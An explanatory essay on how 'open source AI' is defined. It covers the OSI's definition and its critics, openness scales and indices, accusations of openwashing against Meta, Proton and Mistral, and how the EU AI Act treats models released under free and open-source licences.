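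The OSI also raises a problem familiar from Debian's debate, that a model could lose its open source status if its data became unavailable. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a large public collection of text that its hosts took down after an allegation of copyright infringement. The OSI thinks the Pile may be legal to share in Japan and is unsure about the EU. If openness required the original data, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, or might have stopped being open source when the Pile was taken down. With data information, a skilled person can replace the missing parts with similar text, and Pythia's status stays the same.

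Federated learning raises a further difficulty because nobody ever assembles a single dataset that could be published. Several hospitals, for example, might each train a copy of a model on their own records and send only the changes in the weights to a central server. The OSI would accept such a model if its developers released all the code and instructions for repeating the training elsewhere.

Finally, the OSI thinks a strict rule would penalise developers for being honest about their training data, because publishing all of it makes them easier to sue. It suspects that proprietary developers trained on much the same questionable material as the Pile contains, but this is harder to prove because they do not disclose their data.

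The argument about stability is strong, since it would be odd for a model to change status without its weights changing. The niche argument is weaker, because the OSAID already admits only a niche of models. All five models that passed in 2024 came with their training data or a way to rebuild it, and none was a medical model with private records. Requiring developers to publish their data, whatever its copyright status, would therefore have excluded few models that the OSI wanted to include. The OSI's objection holds mainly against a rule that every document must carry a free licence, which would exclude many more models, including OLMo, and leave models such as Comma.

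The OSI's descriptions of the preferred form for making changes are also in tension. The FAQ states that training data is not necessarily part of what practitioners use to modify a trained model. Yet the FAQ and the OSI's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* both list "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. A programmer's need for data to change a model doesn't depend on whether the developer can legally share it, so if public-domain X-rays are part of the preferred form, X-rays in a hospital's private files are too.

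The OSI could avoid this by presenting the rule as an exception instead of an interpretation. There is precedent, since the GNU Project has long allowed free programs to rely on certain nonfree system libraries, and the OSI cites these compromises in its defence. The disagreement with the FSF would then be fairly narrow. Both would agree that private medical data is useful for changing a model and that the model's developer may have good reason to withhold it. The OSI would call the model open source anyway, while the FSF would call it nonfree but perhaps excusable.

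### The critics and the replies

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objected three days after the release in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), calling the release the moment that advocates of software freedom had "feared for decades". Kühn's main complaint is that the OSAID requires too little disclosure and licensing of training data for the public to reproduce the process by which a developer built a model. Kühn also thinks the OSI acted too early, when the field was young and had few systems to examine, and that by insisting on a definition some of them could already meet, it tended to treat whatever the first developers had done as legitimate. Kühn would have preferred the OSI to publish recommendations and wait.

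The OSI replies that the original Open Source Definition does not require reproduction either. Many open source programs do not have "reproducible builds", meaning that two people who compile the same source code may get slightly different files. The OSI says that both of its definitions enable reproduction without requiring it.

This comparison does not help the OSI much. Someone whose compiled file differs slightly from the developer's still has all the developer's source code to read and change, whereas someone with only a description of the training data lacks the data itself. A closer parallel would be a program whose developer withheld some of the source files and described in detail what those files did. A skilled programmer might well be able to write replacements, but the program would not meet the Open Source Definition.

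Kühn's point about timing is harder to judge. The requirement for existing examples did influence the result, since the OSI designed its hypothesis so that Pythia would qualify. But the FSF's experience suggests that waiting might have left the OSI without a definition for years. The FSF still has no final criteria more than two years after its preliminary statement, and companies have kept calling open-weight models open source in the meantime. The OSI at least gave journalists and lawmakers a document to cite.

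Bruce Perens has a simpler reason for rejecting the OSAID. He holds that training data is source code, so the original Open Source Definition already covers AI and a second one is unnecessary. The OSI answers that nobody programs a model by writing its training data, because the model's behaviour emerges from training in ways that even its developers can't fully explain. Like the objection on the OSI's forum, this is a reason not to equate data with source code, but it doesn't show that users can do without the data. The data may be more useful when people can learn little from reading the weights.

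Amanda Brock heads OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology in Britain. A year after the definition's release, she told FOSS Force (2025) that OpenUK avoids the term "open source AI" wherever possible and talks about "AI openness" instead. FOSS Force summed up her advice and Perens's as "just avoid OSAID", and worried about what the dispute meant for open source as a whole.

By avoiding the term, OpenUK can report exactly what each developer has released without taking sides. Other people will still use the term, however, and legislators can't avoid it because it is already in their statutes. Jordan Maris, the OSI's EU policy analyst, argues that governments are writing laws with special provisions for open source AI, and that without a clear definition the phrase becomes a marketing slogan.

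Behind all these objections is the question of why the OSI should decide what counts as open source AI. It has no trademark on "open source" and can't stop a company from using the phrase. It has authority over software because programmers, companies and governments have mostly accepted its definition for a quarter of a century. Bruce Perens based that definition on guidelines that Debian's developers had already agreed on and were using. The OSAID had no such history, and Perens opposed it. A broad consultation can partly make up for this, but the OSAID will have the same authority only if people adopt it.

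### Can anyone rebuild a model from a description?

The OSI's compromise works only if data information lets a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system. The FAQ uses "skilled person" in roughly its legal sense, as someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence to do the job. Patent law similarly requires an inventor to describe an invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to make it.

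A description of the training data is sometimes enough to build a comparable model. OpenAI never released WebText, the dataset it used to train GPT-2, but explained that it consisted of web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points. In 2019 two graduate students at Brown University collected pages by the same rule, trained a model as large as the largest GPT-2, and got similar scores on most tests. Complying with the OSAID would have required OpenAI to release its training and filtering code as well, which would have made the students' task easier.

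The OSI gives a similar example. Suppose a developer trains a model on posts that it licensed from Reddit. Another developer can't use that contract, but may be able to extract Reddit posts from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. If the first developer has published enough information for the second to do this, the OSI would call the model open source.

Other data is much harder to replace. The definition refers only to the skill of the person rebuilding the model, though data is often scarcer. A company might train a model on millions of private conversations with its customers and describe in detail how it collected and filtered them. A skilled person with no customers could not use this description. The FAQ's own example has the same limitation. It calls for enough detail that a hospital can create a dataset with an identical structure from its own patients' records, which is possible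 only with access to such records.

The meaning of "substantially equivalent" is also unclear, because the OSAID doesn't say how to measure it. Suppose two models for finding fractures each misread 100 of the same 1,000 X-rays. If they misread the same 100, they always agree, but if they misread a different 100, they disagree on 200. Someone comparing only their overall scores would call them equivalent in both cases. But a doctor who wanted to know why the original model missed a particular fracture would learn little from a second model that made different mistakes.

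Data information therefore has the same weakness as Mahinovs's proposal for Debian, because it helps people replace a model more than it helps them study it. A researcher who suspects that the developer mislabelled some X-rays can read the developer's account of the labelling but can't check the labels.

Nobody is responsible for checking whether a description of training data is good enough. The OSI reviews licences and other legal documents, but has said that it will not review individual AI systems, just as it does not review individual programs. It regards the difficulties of the 2024 reviews as a reason for this policy. But anyone can cheaply test a developer's claim about ordinary software by compiling the source code and running the result. The only complete test of data information is to gather the data and train the model, which would cost millions of dollars for the largest models.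 Even then, a poor result might not prove the description inadequate, because the OSI accepts that developers have trouble repeating their own training runs.

Reviewers could run the data-preparation code on a sample, check whether the listed sources are still available, or train a much smaller model by the same method. These tests would take fewer resources than rebuilding the full system. They wouldn't prove that it could be rebuilt, but they would expose a description too vague to use. The OSAID doesn't require any of them, so a developer's statement that its model qualifies usually rests on the developer's own judgement. The OSAID has no equivalent of the patent offices and courts that decide whether an inventor's description is adequate.

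### Revising the definition

The OSI has always called version 1.0 a first step. In 2025 its staff said that they would change the definition as the technology matured, and asked to hear from developers of systems other than generative AI, in fields such as biotechnology, medicine and computer vision. Their input would help to correct an imbalance, since three of the four working groups in 2024 had studied language models. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a talk scheduled for that autumn, was to include an update on recommendations to the OSI's board for steps towards a new version, according to its abstract.

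The Open Source Initiative's position on open-weight models has stayed much the same. It treats open source as a threshold and rejects the idea that openness is a spectrum. In September 2026, while American companies were publicly defending open weights, it welcomed such releases but said that they let people exercise "some freedoms, but not all, and only to a certain degree". People can run an open-weight model on their own computers, choose who hosts it and fine-tune it on data that they keep to themselves. But they can't fully study it, and their ability to modify it is limited. The weights give them limited information about why the model gave a certain answer or whether to trust it.

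The statement cites research on how OLMo acquires and forgets facts to show what open source AI adds, and says the research was possible only because OLMo is open source AI. This example supports the critics more than it supports the OSAID. The study depended on the original training text and on partly trained versions of the model, and a developer with a good reason to withhold its data could comply with the OSAID without releasing either. The Open Source Initiative accepts a detailed description in place of the data, which would not have been enough for this research.

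The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a new round of discussions on the definition's future, in Raleigh on 21 October 2026 and Barcelona on 27 October, for people from universities, industry, government, civil society and the open source community. The meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what others said but not who said it. This may make it easier for employees to disagree with their employers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see which interests were behind a proposal. In 2024, the working groups' members had voted under their initials on a public spreadsheet.

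The Raleigh meeting was smaller and more selective than the earlier consultation. In its invitation to the *Open Source AI Salon*, the Open Source Initiative asked recipients not to share the link, to limit the discussion to "a small group of experts", though they could suggest colleagues. A small group may well produce clearer wording than a vote by 32 people on a list of components, but critics who thought the first process was arranged to reach a particular result are unlikely to find a private one more convincing.

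The OSI could easily improve the definition by adding what its FAQ already says, that developers must supply any data they are legally free to share. This would not satisfy Kühn or Perens, but the OSI could keep its exception for medical records. Deciding who checks the descriptions would be harder, because the OSI would have to take on the reviewing it has so far refused to do or find another organisation to do it. When the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) appeared on 1 December, the organisation's website still listed version 1.0 as its definition.

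## Openness as a matter of degree, and openwashing

The FSF and the OSI disagree about training data, but both treat a release as either open or not. Many researchers who study AI releases think a model can be open to different degrees in different respects. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) cites a study that identified 98 concepts of openness in different fields.

*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) makes the most detailed case for treating openness as a matter of degree. It calls openness "composite", because a developer can release the data, weights, code and documentation separately, and "gradient", because each of these can be more or less open. The European Open Source AI Index, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse run at Radboud University in the Netherlands, compares openness to press freedom. Researchers can measure temperature with a thermometer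 alone, but to rate a country's press freedom they look at its laws, politics and culture.

They also think a single line between open and closed is easy to exploit. If an approved licence were enough to make a model open, a company could release only the weights, the part people can learn least from, under that licence and keep the rest secret. They cite the precedent of fair trade coffee, which began as a way to get farmers better terms. Large companies such as Starbucks and Nestlé then adopted the label, and its standards weakened.

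### Three scales

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face proposed one of the first scales of access to generative AI in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Its six levels are fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through the cloud or an API (which lets other programs send requests), downloadable, and fully open. DeepSeek-V4 belongs at the fifth level and Olmo 3 at the sixth. The scale is meant to help developers choose how to release a system. A closed release concentrates power with the developer, while an open one makes it harder to limit risks.

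The gradient says little about licences. As White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, point out, it classes both BLOOM and EleutherAI's GPT-J as open, although BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses and GPT-J's does not. Their own framework, which came out of a Linux Foundation project, lists 17 components of a release and sorts models into three classes:

| Class | What the developer must release |
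|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card (a summary of the training data) |
| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data and any supporting tools |
| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, the data-preparation code and weights from intermediate stages of training |

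White and colleagues do not regard these classes as degrees of openness. They agree with the OSI that a component is either open or not, depending on its licence, and say that the classes measure "completeness", meaning how many of the components are there. A model with use restrictions on its weights gets no class at all, however much its developer discloses. They make an exception for the training data, which may carry any licence or none, so a developer can reach Class I with web pages that other people own. (A later passage in the same paper says the data must be under an open licence.)

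The OSAID fits none of the three classes exactly. It requires the data-preparation code, which belongs to Class I, but accepts a description in place of the data. A Class II model could therefore fail the OSAID, and a model that passes the OSAID could fall short of Class I. Class III requires much less than the FSF or the OSI does, but White and colleagues say it includes everything people need to study and modify a model. Under a strict reading, many open-weight releases would still fail to qualify for Class III because their developers publish too little about the data to fill a data card.

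The framework relies on developers to classify their own models. They enter each model's components and licences in an online form, which works out the class and supplies a badge. Anyone who thinks a badge is wrong can file a dispute.

The European index instead relies on a small team of academics and volunteers, who link each judgement to public evidence. It grew out of a leaderboard that opened in July 2023, and it assesses 14 main features:

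- Availability: the training data and the weights, each for both the base model and the finished one, and the training code.
- Documentation: the notes on the code, a description of the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet about the data.
- Access: a packaged version, an API and the licences.

In the 2024 version, a feature earned one point if it was open, half a point if it was partly open and none if it was closed. A developer that published both sets of model weights and nothing else would have got two points out of 14. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weighted all features equally for simplicity, so a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the base model's training data. They accept that other weightings would suit other purposes, and that someone who needs to know what a model was trained on should give the training data more weight.

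### Two models on one scale

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) publishes a simpler index, which makes it easy to see how a score comes about. It gives up to three points for each of six items and converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. DeepSeek V3.2, the predecessor of V4, and Ai2's Olmo 3 compare as follows:

| Item | What earns three points | DeepSeek V3.2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
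| Access to the weights | Anyone can download them | 3 | 3 |
| Licence for the weights | No meaningful limits | 3 | 3 |
| Access to the training data | The developer shares all of it | 0 | 3 |
| Licence for the training data | No meaningful limits | 0 | 1 |
| Account of the methods | All the key technical details | 2 | 3 |
| Training code | The whole process, with commercial use allowed | 0 | 3 |
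| Total out of 18 | | 8 | 16 |
| Score out of 100 | | 44 | 89 |

The specification from Artificial Analysis lists all of Olmo 3's scores and most of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's remaining scores, for its MIT licence, its missing training code and the licence on data it never released, come from applying the same rules. Olmo 3 loses two points because its data licence requires users to credit the source. No model the company assessed for the launch got full marks.

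Calling both models "open" hides four rows of differences, while calling only Olmo 3 open hides the first two rows, which matter most to a business that just wants to run a model on its own computers.

The total score also hides which freedoms users have. DeepSeek V3.2 gives its users freedom 0 and Meta's Llama 3.3 does not, yet Llama gets at least seven points, only one fewer than DeepSeek, because Meta disclosed slightly more about its data.

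According to the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry, DeepSeek revealed only that the base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English, and that later training used 1.5 million examples. Its repository held no training code, and the index found no datasheet or peer-reviewed paper. The index's *OLMo* entry links to data, code and documentation for every stage, but it lists no packaged version or API, while DeepSeek R1 has both. A user with little technical skill might find DeepSeek R1 easier to obtain, even though it is less open.

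### What the surveys found

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's 2024 survey covered 40 text generators and six image generators that were described as open. Among the text generators, OLMo, BloomZ (a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions) and LLM360's Amber ranked near the top. Roughly the bottom third offered the weights and little else, and models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked low. Stable Diffusion was by far the most open image generator.

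*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) surveys 40 influential language models, both open and closed, from 2019 to 2023. About half had open weights, but most developers did not release their training data or safety tests.

By 27 August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index listed 123 models or model families. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, came first, followed by Apertus, BloomZ and OLMo. OpenAI's gpt-oss was 61st, DeepSeek V3.2 74th, Llama 4 86th, Mistral Large 3 96th and Alibaba's Qwen 118th. Long runs of the list are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that many models are tied and that small differences in rank mean little.

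The ranking agrees only partly with the OSI's 2024 verdicts. Of the five models that passed the OSI's review, OLMo, Amber and Pythia are in the top ten and Google's T5 is 21st, but LLM360's Crystal, which apparently passed as CrystalCoder, is 111th. The index assesses the chat version as well as the base model, which may explain some of the difference. LLM360 also reviewed its own model for the OSI. Conversely, BloomZ is third on the index although its weights carry a RAIL licence, which neither the FSF nor the OSI accepts and which would exclude it from all three classes of the Model Openness Framework.

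Liesenfeld and Dingemanse nevertheless concluded that BloomZ, unlike Llama 2, could "substantially claim open source status". That conclusion is hard to defend if "open source" means the same as it does for software, where no amount of documentation makes up for a ban on certain uses. It makes more sense as a judgement about how much outsiders can learn from a release.

Whether a company publishes its weights is also a poor guide to how much it discloses overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies on what they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Developers with open weights, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta, scored higher on average than those without. But the index called the high-profile open developers "quite opaque", and some companies scored well without releasing any weights.

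Some of the correlation in such studies comes from their method. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pre-training, found more disclosure among open source models but acknowledged that this was partly to be expected, because it had used the availability of data and code both to decide which models were open source and to score their disclosure.

### "Open weights" as a category of its own

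Another approach reserves "open source" for models that meet a strict definition and gives the rest another name. People already use "open weights" loosely for any model whose weights they can download, and two groups have tried to give the term a formal definition.

In June 2023 the investment firm OSS Capital began collecting comments on a draft definition of open weights. Heather Meeker, a lawyer and partner at the firm, explained in *Toward an Open Weights Definition* (2023) that licences for weights should follow the four freedoms closely but be adapted to the nature of neural networks. Under this approach DeepSeek-V4 would have open weights, but Llama 4 would not because of its licence restrictions.

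The Open Source Alliance, a group convened by Sam Johnston, later published an Open Weight Definition, as *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (Bridgwater, 2025) reported in January 2025. The definition covers models that are "freely available for others to use and share" (Journal of Cyber Policy, *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"*). Its first requirement is free redistribution (Belshaw, *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?*). The definition sets a minimum that developers may exceed. Johnston wanted buyers and regulators to be able to tell open source AI from models that are "merely available for use".

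The OSAID holds weights released on their own to the same standard as a whole system, but it is compatible with the Open Weight Definition. A developer whose release meets that definition but not the OSAID could say so.

A separate name has worked reasonably well in at least one case. OpenAI calls gpt-oss "open weight" and avoids "open source". Tessl, a software company, thinks this spared OpenAI the backlash that Meta had attracted. OpenAI kept some association with open source, though, since "oss" is the usual abbreviation for open source software. "Open weights" still has both a loose and a strict meaning, so buyers have to read the licence. Artificial Analysis gives Llama 4 full marks for open weights and deducts points for the licence separately, while a definition based on the four freedoms would exclude the model.

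### The charge of openwashing

Critics of loose labels often accuse developers of openwashing. To support the charge, they have to show that the developer called its product open, that the product lacks something that "open" implies, and that people were likely to be misled. The second point depends on which definition of "open" is used, so some cases are much clearer than others.

The clearest cases of openwashing involve a claim that anyone could check. Proton, known for private e-mail, advertised its AI assistant Lumo as "fully open source, so anyone can verify that it's private and secure". When the European Open Source AI Index examined Lumo in August 2025, it objected that Proton claimed to build on open source language models without saying which ones, and it declared Lumo the least open of the assistants that called themselves open. Lumo still ranked last a year later. This is a problem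 regardless of one's view about training data, because people can't verify a system without knowing what is in it.

Meta introduced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", although the licence excluded some companies and forbade some uses. The Open Source Definition had ruled out both kinds of restriction for software since 1998.

The charge against Mistral is easier to dispute. When Mistral released its Mistral 3 family in December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index accused it of openwashing for treating "open-weight" and "open-source" as the same thing while keeping the training data secret. The accusation depends on the view that an open source model needs documented data. The OSAID and the FSF support this view, but some Debian developers consider weights an adequate form of source code. Someone who agreed with them would not be deceiving anybody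 by calling Mistral's models open source.

Developers gain publicity from the label. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that almost all news reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 repeated Meta's claim. They use the term "release by blogpost" for when a company announces a model with tables of test results but no peer-reviewed paper, and so looks scientific and open without doing the work that either requires. In the EU the label also brings legal benefits. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse believe openwashing hurts smaller groups that publish everything, because funders see less reason to support an open alternative when a large company already seems to offer one. This is plausible, but they give no figures on funding, and Olmo and Apertus have both appeared or grown since they wrote.

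Developers can reply that words mean what people use them to mean, and that usage has changed. Google was already marketing its language model BERT as open source in 2018, a practice the European Open Source AI Index's *News overview* criticizes. There was no agreed definition of open source AI until the OSAID in 2024, and many still reject it.

Some evidence also suggests that experienced users care mostly about weights. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Its members knew that most "open" releases lacked training data and code, and argued about it. But they thought they couldn't retrain a large model themselves, so they judged releases by what they could do with the weights.

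This reply helps Mistral more than Meta, because the meaning of "open source" was unsettled for training data but well settled for licences, and Meta's licence did not qualify. The forum's members are also unusually well informed. They were not misled, but a hospital manager or a journalist who reads that a model is open source may well assume that experts can inspect how it was made. The study shows that these users value weights, but they could still want an accurate name for them.

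A second possible reply is that publishing weights is a costly gift. The main training run for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about $13.5 million, and anyone may now use the resulting model at no charge. It seems ungrateful to attack a company for giving away less than it could have.

However, giving away a model that was expensive to build does not make it accurate to call the model open. Companies have long given away proprietary programs that were expensive to write, and those programs are not considered open source. Releasing a model may also serve the company's own interests. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) describes openness as a strategic matter and no longer a purely technical choice.

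The reply is better as an argument about how to criticise. If companies that release weights get worse press than those that release nothing, some may decide to release nothing. Critics can avoid this by welcoming the release of the weights while objecting to the word, as the OSI did in September 2026.

### A scale or a line

A scale gives people much more information than a label, and developers get credit for each improvement. A company that publishes its training code but describes its data only vaguely would raise its score on the European index but still fail under the OSAID.

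But a scale lets almost anyone claim to be somewhat open. Anthropic has never released the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet the model earned two of the three points for access to weights on Artificial Analysis's index because customers could use it through an API that showed all of its output. Artificial Analysis did not call Claude open, but a company could cite such points in its marketing.

Scales can be manipulated as well. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expect companies to lobby for the most weight to go to the criteria that are easiest to meet, and admit that their account of how to turn judgements into scores is also "a manual for lobbyists". They object that a single line between open and closed gives lobbyists a single target, but this objection applies in part to their own method. A scale gives lobbyists many targets, and the public is less likely to notice a change in the weighting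 of model cards than a change in the definition of open source.

A yes-or-no definition of open source AI is useful because people can act on it. A city council that wants to buy only open source AI has to be able to reject a bid, and legislators who exempt open source models from a law have to define which ones qualify. But such a definition puts very different models in the same category. Under the OSAID, DeepSeek-V4 and a model that nobody outside its developer can download are both "not open source", even though anyone can run, fine-tune and share DeepSeek-V4.

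The two methods can be combined. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggest that regulators could take a detailed assessment and choose a cut-off, much as the EU divides appliances into energy classes. A cut-off on the total score would be a mistake, because good documentation could then compensate for a restrictive licence, as it does for BloomZ. The Model Openness Framework avoids this by requiring every item in a class. A council could do the same with its own list of requirements. If it needed to fine-tune a model and run it on its own servers, it could require downloadable weights under a licence with no use restrictions, and DeepSeek-V4 would qualify. If it had to explain to residents why the model turned down their housing applications, it could also require the training data and code, but it would have far fewer models to choose from.

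## What the word "open" changes in law

Developers have to work with whatever definition of "open" a legislature has chosen. The EU's 2024 AI Act exempts them from some duties if they release a model under a "free and open-source licence". The phrase comes from software, and its meaning in the Act matches neither the FSF's position on AI nor the OSI's. American federal law has no comparable exemption, although officials and members of Congress increasingly treat open-weight models as a separate category.

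### Duties under the AI Act

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, which are the products people build with models. The rules on general-purpose models matter most to developers of open-weight models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company in China or the United States that offers its model to Europeans for download is also a provider.

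The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the main provision as it stood in July 2026, lists four duties for providers. Article 54 adds a fifth, for providers outside the EU, and models with "systemic risk" carry more. An open licence affects them as follows:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Model under a free and open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
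| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build the model into their own systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
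| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

Providers that release a model under an open licence still have two duties concerning training data, which are to have a copyright policy and to summarise the data. The European Commission (2025) explains that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data or how the developer complied with copyright law. The policy must include a way to identify and respect authors' and publishers' opt-outs from text and data mining. Providers must use an official template for the summary, and the Commission's *General FAQ* on that template confirms that this applies to open-source models as well.

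A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, but may argue that the model is not that capable.

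The European Commission's *Recital 104*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains why these models are denied an exemption. Transparency and an open licence are not enough by themselves to excuse a provider when a model could cause harm on this scale. This fits the exemption's purpose, which is to spare developers from documenting what they have already made public. Publishing weights lets others test a model for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has done so.

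The Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines may be rare at first. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when those fail.

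People who fine-tune an open-weight model usually take on none of these duties. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, they become providers only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that much computation would cost about $4.5 million at the prices used earlier for retraining. Someone who passed that threshold with an ordinary model would have to document only the changes, but a provider of a modified systemic-risk model has all the duties.

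### What counts as a free and open-source licence

The Act doesn't define the phrase in detail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) supply much of the missing detail. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

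A licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence: a limit to research or non-commercial use, a ban on redistribution, a threshold on the number of users, and a requirement to buy a separate licence for certain commercial uses. A licence may include copyleft terms and require users to credit the developer. A developer may check users' identities before a download for security, as long as the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

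So far the guidelines are close to the four freedoms, but they are less consistent about use restrictions. One paragraph says that a licence should allow use without restrictions, except on attribution and the terms of redistribution. A later one lets developers add "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided these terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, lists this permission among the differences.

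Some Responsible AI Licences might therefore qualify for the exemption. BLOOM's ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime could count as protecting fundamental rights. Google's ban on using Gemma for pornography would be harder to defend as a proportionate safety measure, because it covers lawful, harmless material. The FSF and the OSI reject both licences, whether or not the restrictions are proportionate. A developer who wants the exemption and also wants to forbid certain uses has to guess which restrictions the Commission will accept, as no court has yet clarified this.

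The Commission also describes free and open-source licensing as a form of licensing that "makes use of copyright", but copyright may not protect weights at all. Denying the exemption for that reason would be perverse, since users of unprotected weights would have more freedom than the licence gave them. The Commission's broader description of a licence as a grant of permissions probably avoids the problem.

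### Charging and publication

The EU's test departs further from the free-software definition on price. Developers may sell free software, but a provider loses the exemption if it requires payment for access to the model or for using, changing or sharing it. Suppose a company sold copies of a model under the GPL, together with all its training data and code under free licences. The model could be free software, yet its provider would have to do the full paperwork. (The guidelines make an exception for transactions between very small businesses.)

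The Commission also counts several less obvious arrangements as charging. A provider may not make the model free for academics but charge companies for it, or offer it only on a website where people must pay or look at advertisements. It also may not require users to buy support, or to hand over personal data for any purpose other than keeping the model secure. It may charge for optional services. DeepSeek can charge for access to V4 on its own servers because anyone can download the weights for free and run them elsewhere.

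The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information about its architecture and usage. The usage information covers the kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and can't do, and the tools or instructions people need to build it into a system. The provider doesn't have to publish the training data or training code to qualify for the exemption.

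### Three releases under the test

DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes the test on licensing and publication. The MIT licence allows everything the Commission asks for, and DeepSeek has published the weights, a detailed account of the architecture and instructions for running the model.

However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run took roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, by the estimate used earlier for the cost of retraining. That is only 3% below the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. The threshold applies to cumulative computation, and the later stages of training probably took the total past it. The estimate is too rough to settle the matter, but if it is about right, the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, and the licence does not exempt DeepSeek from any of the Act's obligations.

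Llama 4 fails at the first step because its licence excludes companies above a certain number of users. The licence also withholds rights from people and companies in the EU, which would be a second reason for it to fail. Meta could argue that excluding Europeans means it has not placed the model on the EU market, and so has no duties to be exempt from. That argument would be weak if Meta used Llama 4 in its own European products, since the Commission counts integrating a model into an application as placing it on the market.

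Olmo 3 passes easily. The larger version took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. Ai2 would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, even though anyone can download the content itself. The results for all three are:

| Release | Licence meets the EU test | EU exemption | FSF's standard | OSAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | Probably not, because of its training computation | Nonfree | Fails |
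| Llama 4 | No | No | Nonfree | Fails |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Yes | Yes | Probably nonfree | Probably passes |

The last two columns apply the organisations' published criteria, since neither has ruled on these particular releases.

The difference between the exemption and the OSI's definition is clearer for smaller open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3 model with eight billion weights took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train and has an open source licence, so it should qualify for the exemption. It is not open source AI under the OSAID, because Alibaba hasn't described its training data in enough detail for anyone to rebuild the model. The exemption therefore covers models that both the FSF and the OSI exclude.

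Comma, the model closest to the FSF's standard, may not need an exemption. Training it took between 4 × 10²² and 8 × 10²² operations, depending on the version. That is below the level at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose, so Comma's developers probably have none of these duties.

### Should the test include training data?

The best argument for leaving training data out is that the exemption has a limited purpose. It only excuses providers from preparing two sets of documents and appointing a representative. If they had to publish all their data to qualify, hardly any would. The meaning of "open source AI" is also unsettled. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Baker (2026), a co-founder of the Mozilla project, expects it to remain so until people have more experience building such systems.

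The Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish the summary of the model's training data, whether or not the model is open. An author can therefore check what kinds of sources a company used even if its model is closed, which a stricter definition of "open" would not have made possible.

The consultancy inno3's *Open Source and AI* criticises the Act's definition as minimalist because it does not guarantee access to the training data or a practical way to replicate the model. According to the Act's preamble, publishing the weights, architecture and usage information should count as ensuring "high levels of transparency and openness", but the Commission concedes in its guidelines that an open release may reveal little about the data.

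The exemption even removes some information that users would otherwise get. Providers of closed models must give companies that build on their models documents describing the type and origin of the training data and how it was selected. A hospital that builds a system on a closed model can expect these details, but the provider of an exempt open-weight model doesn't have to supply them. The hospital could test the open model much more thoroughly, and fine-tune it, but as with the spam filter, it could not tell from the weights where a fault came from.

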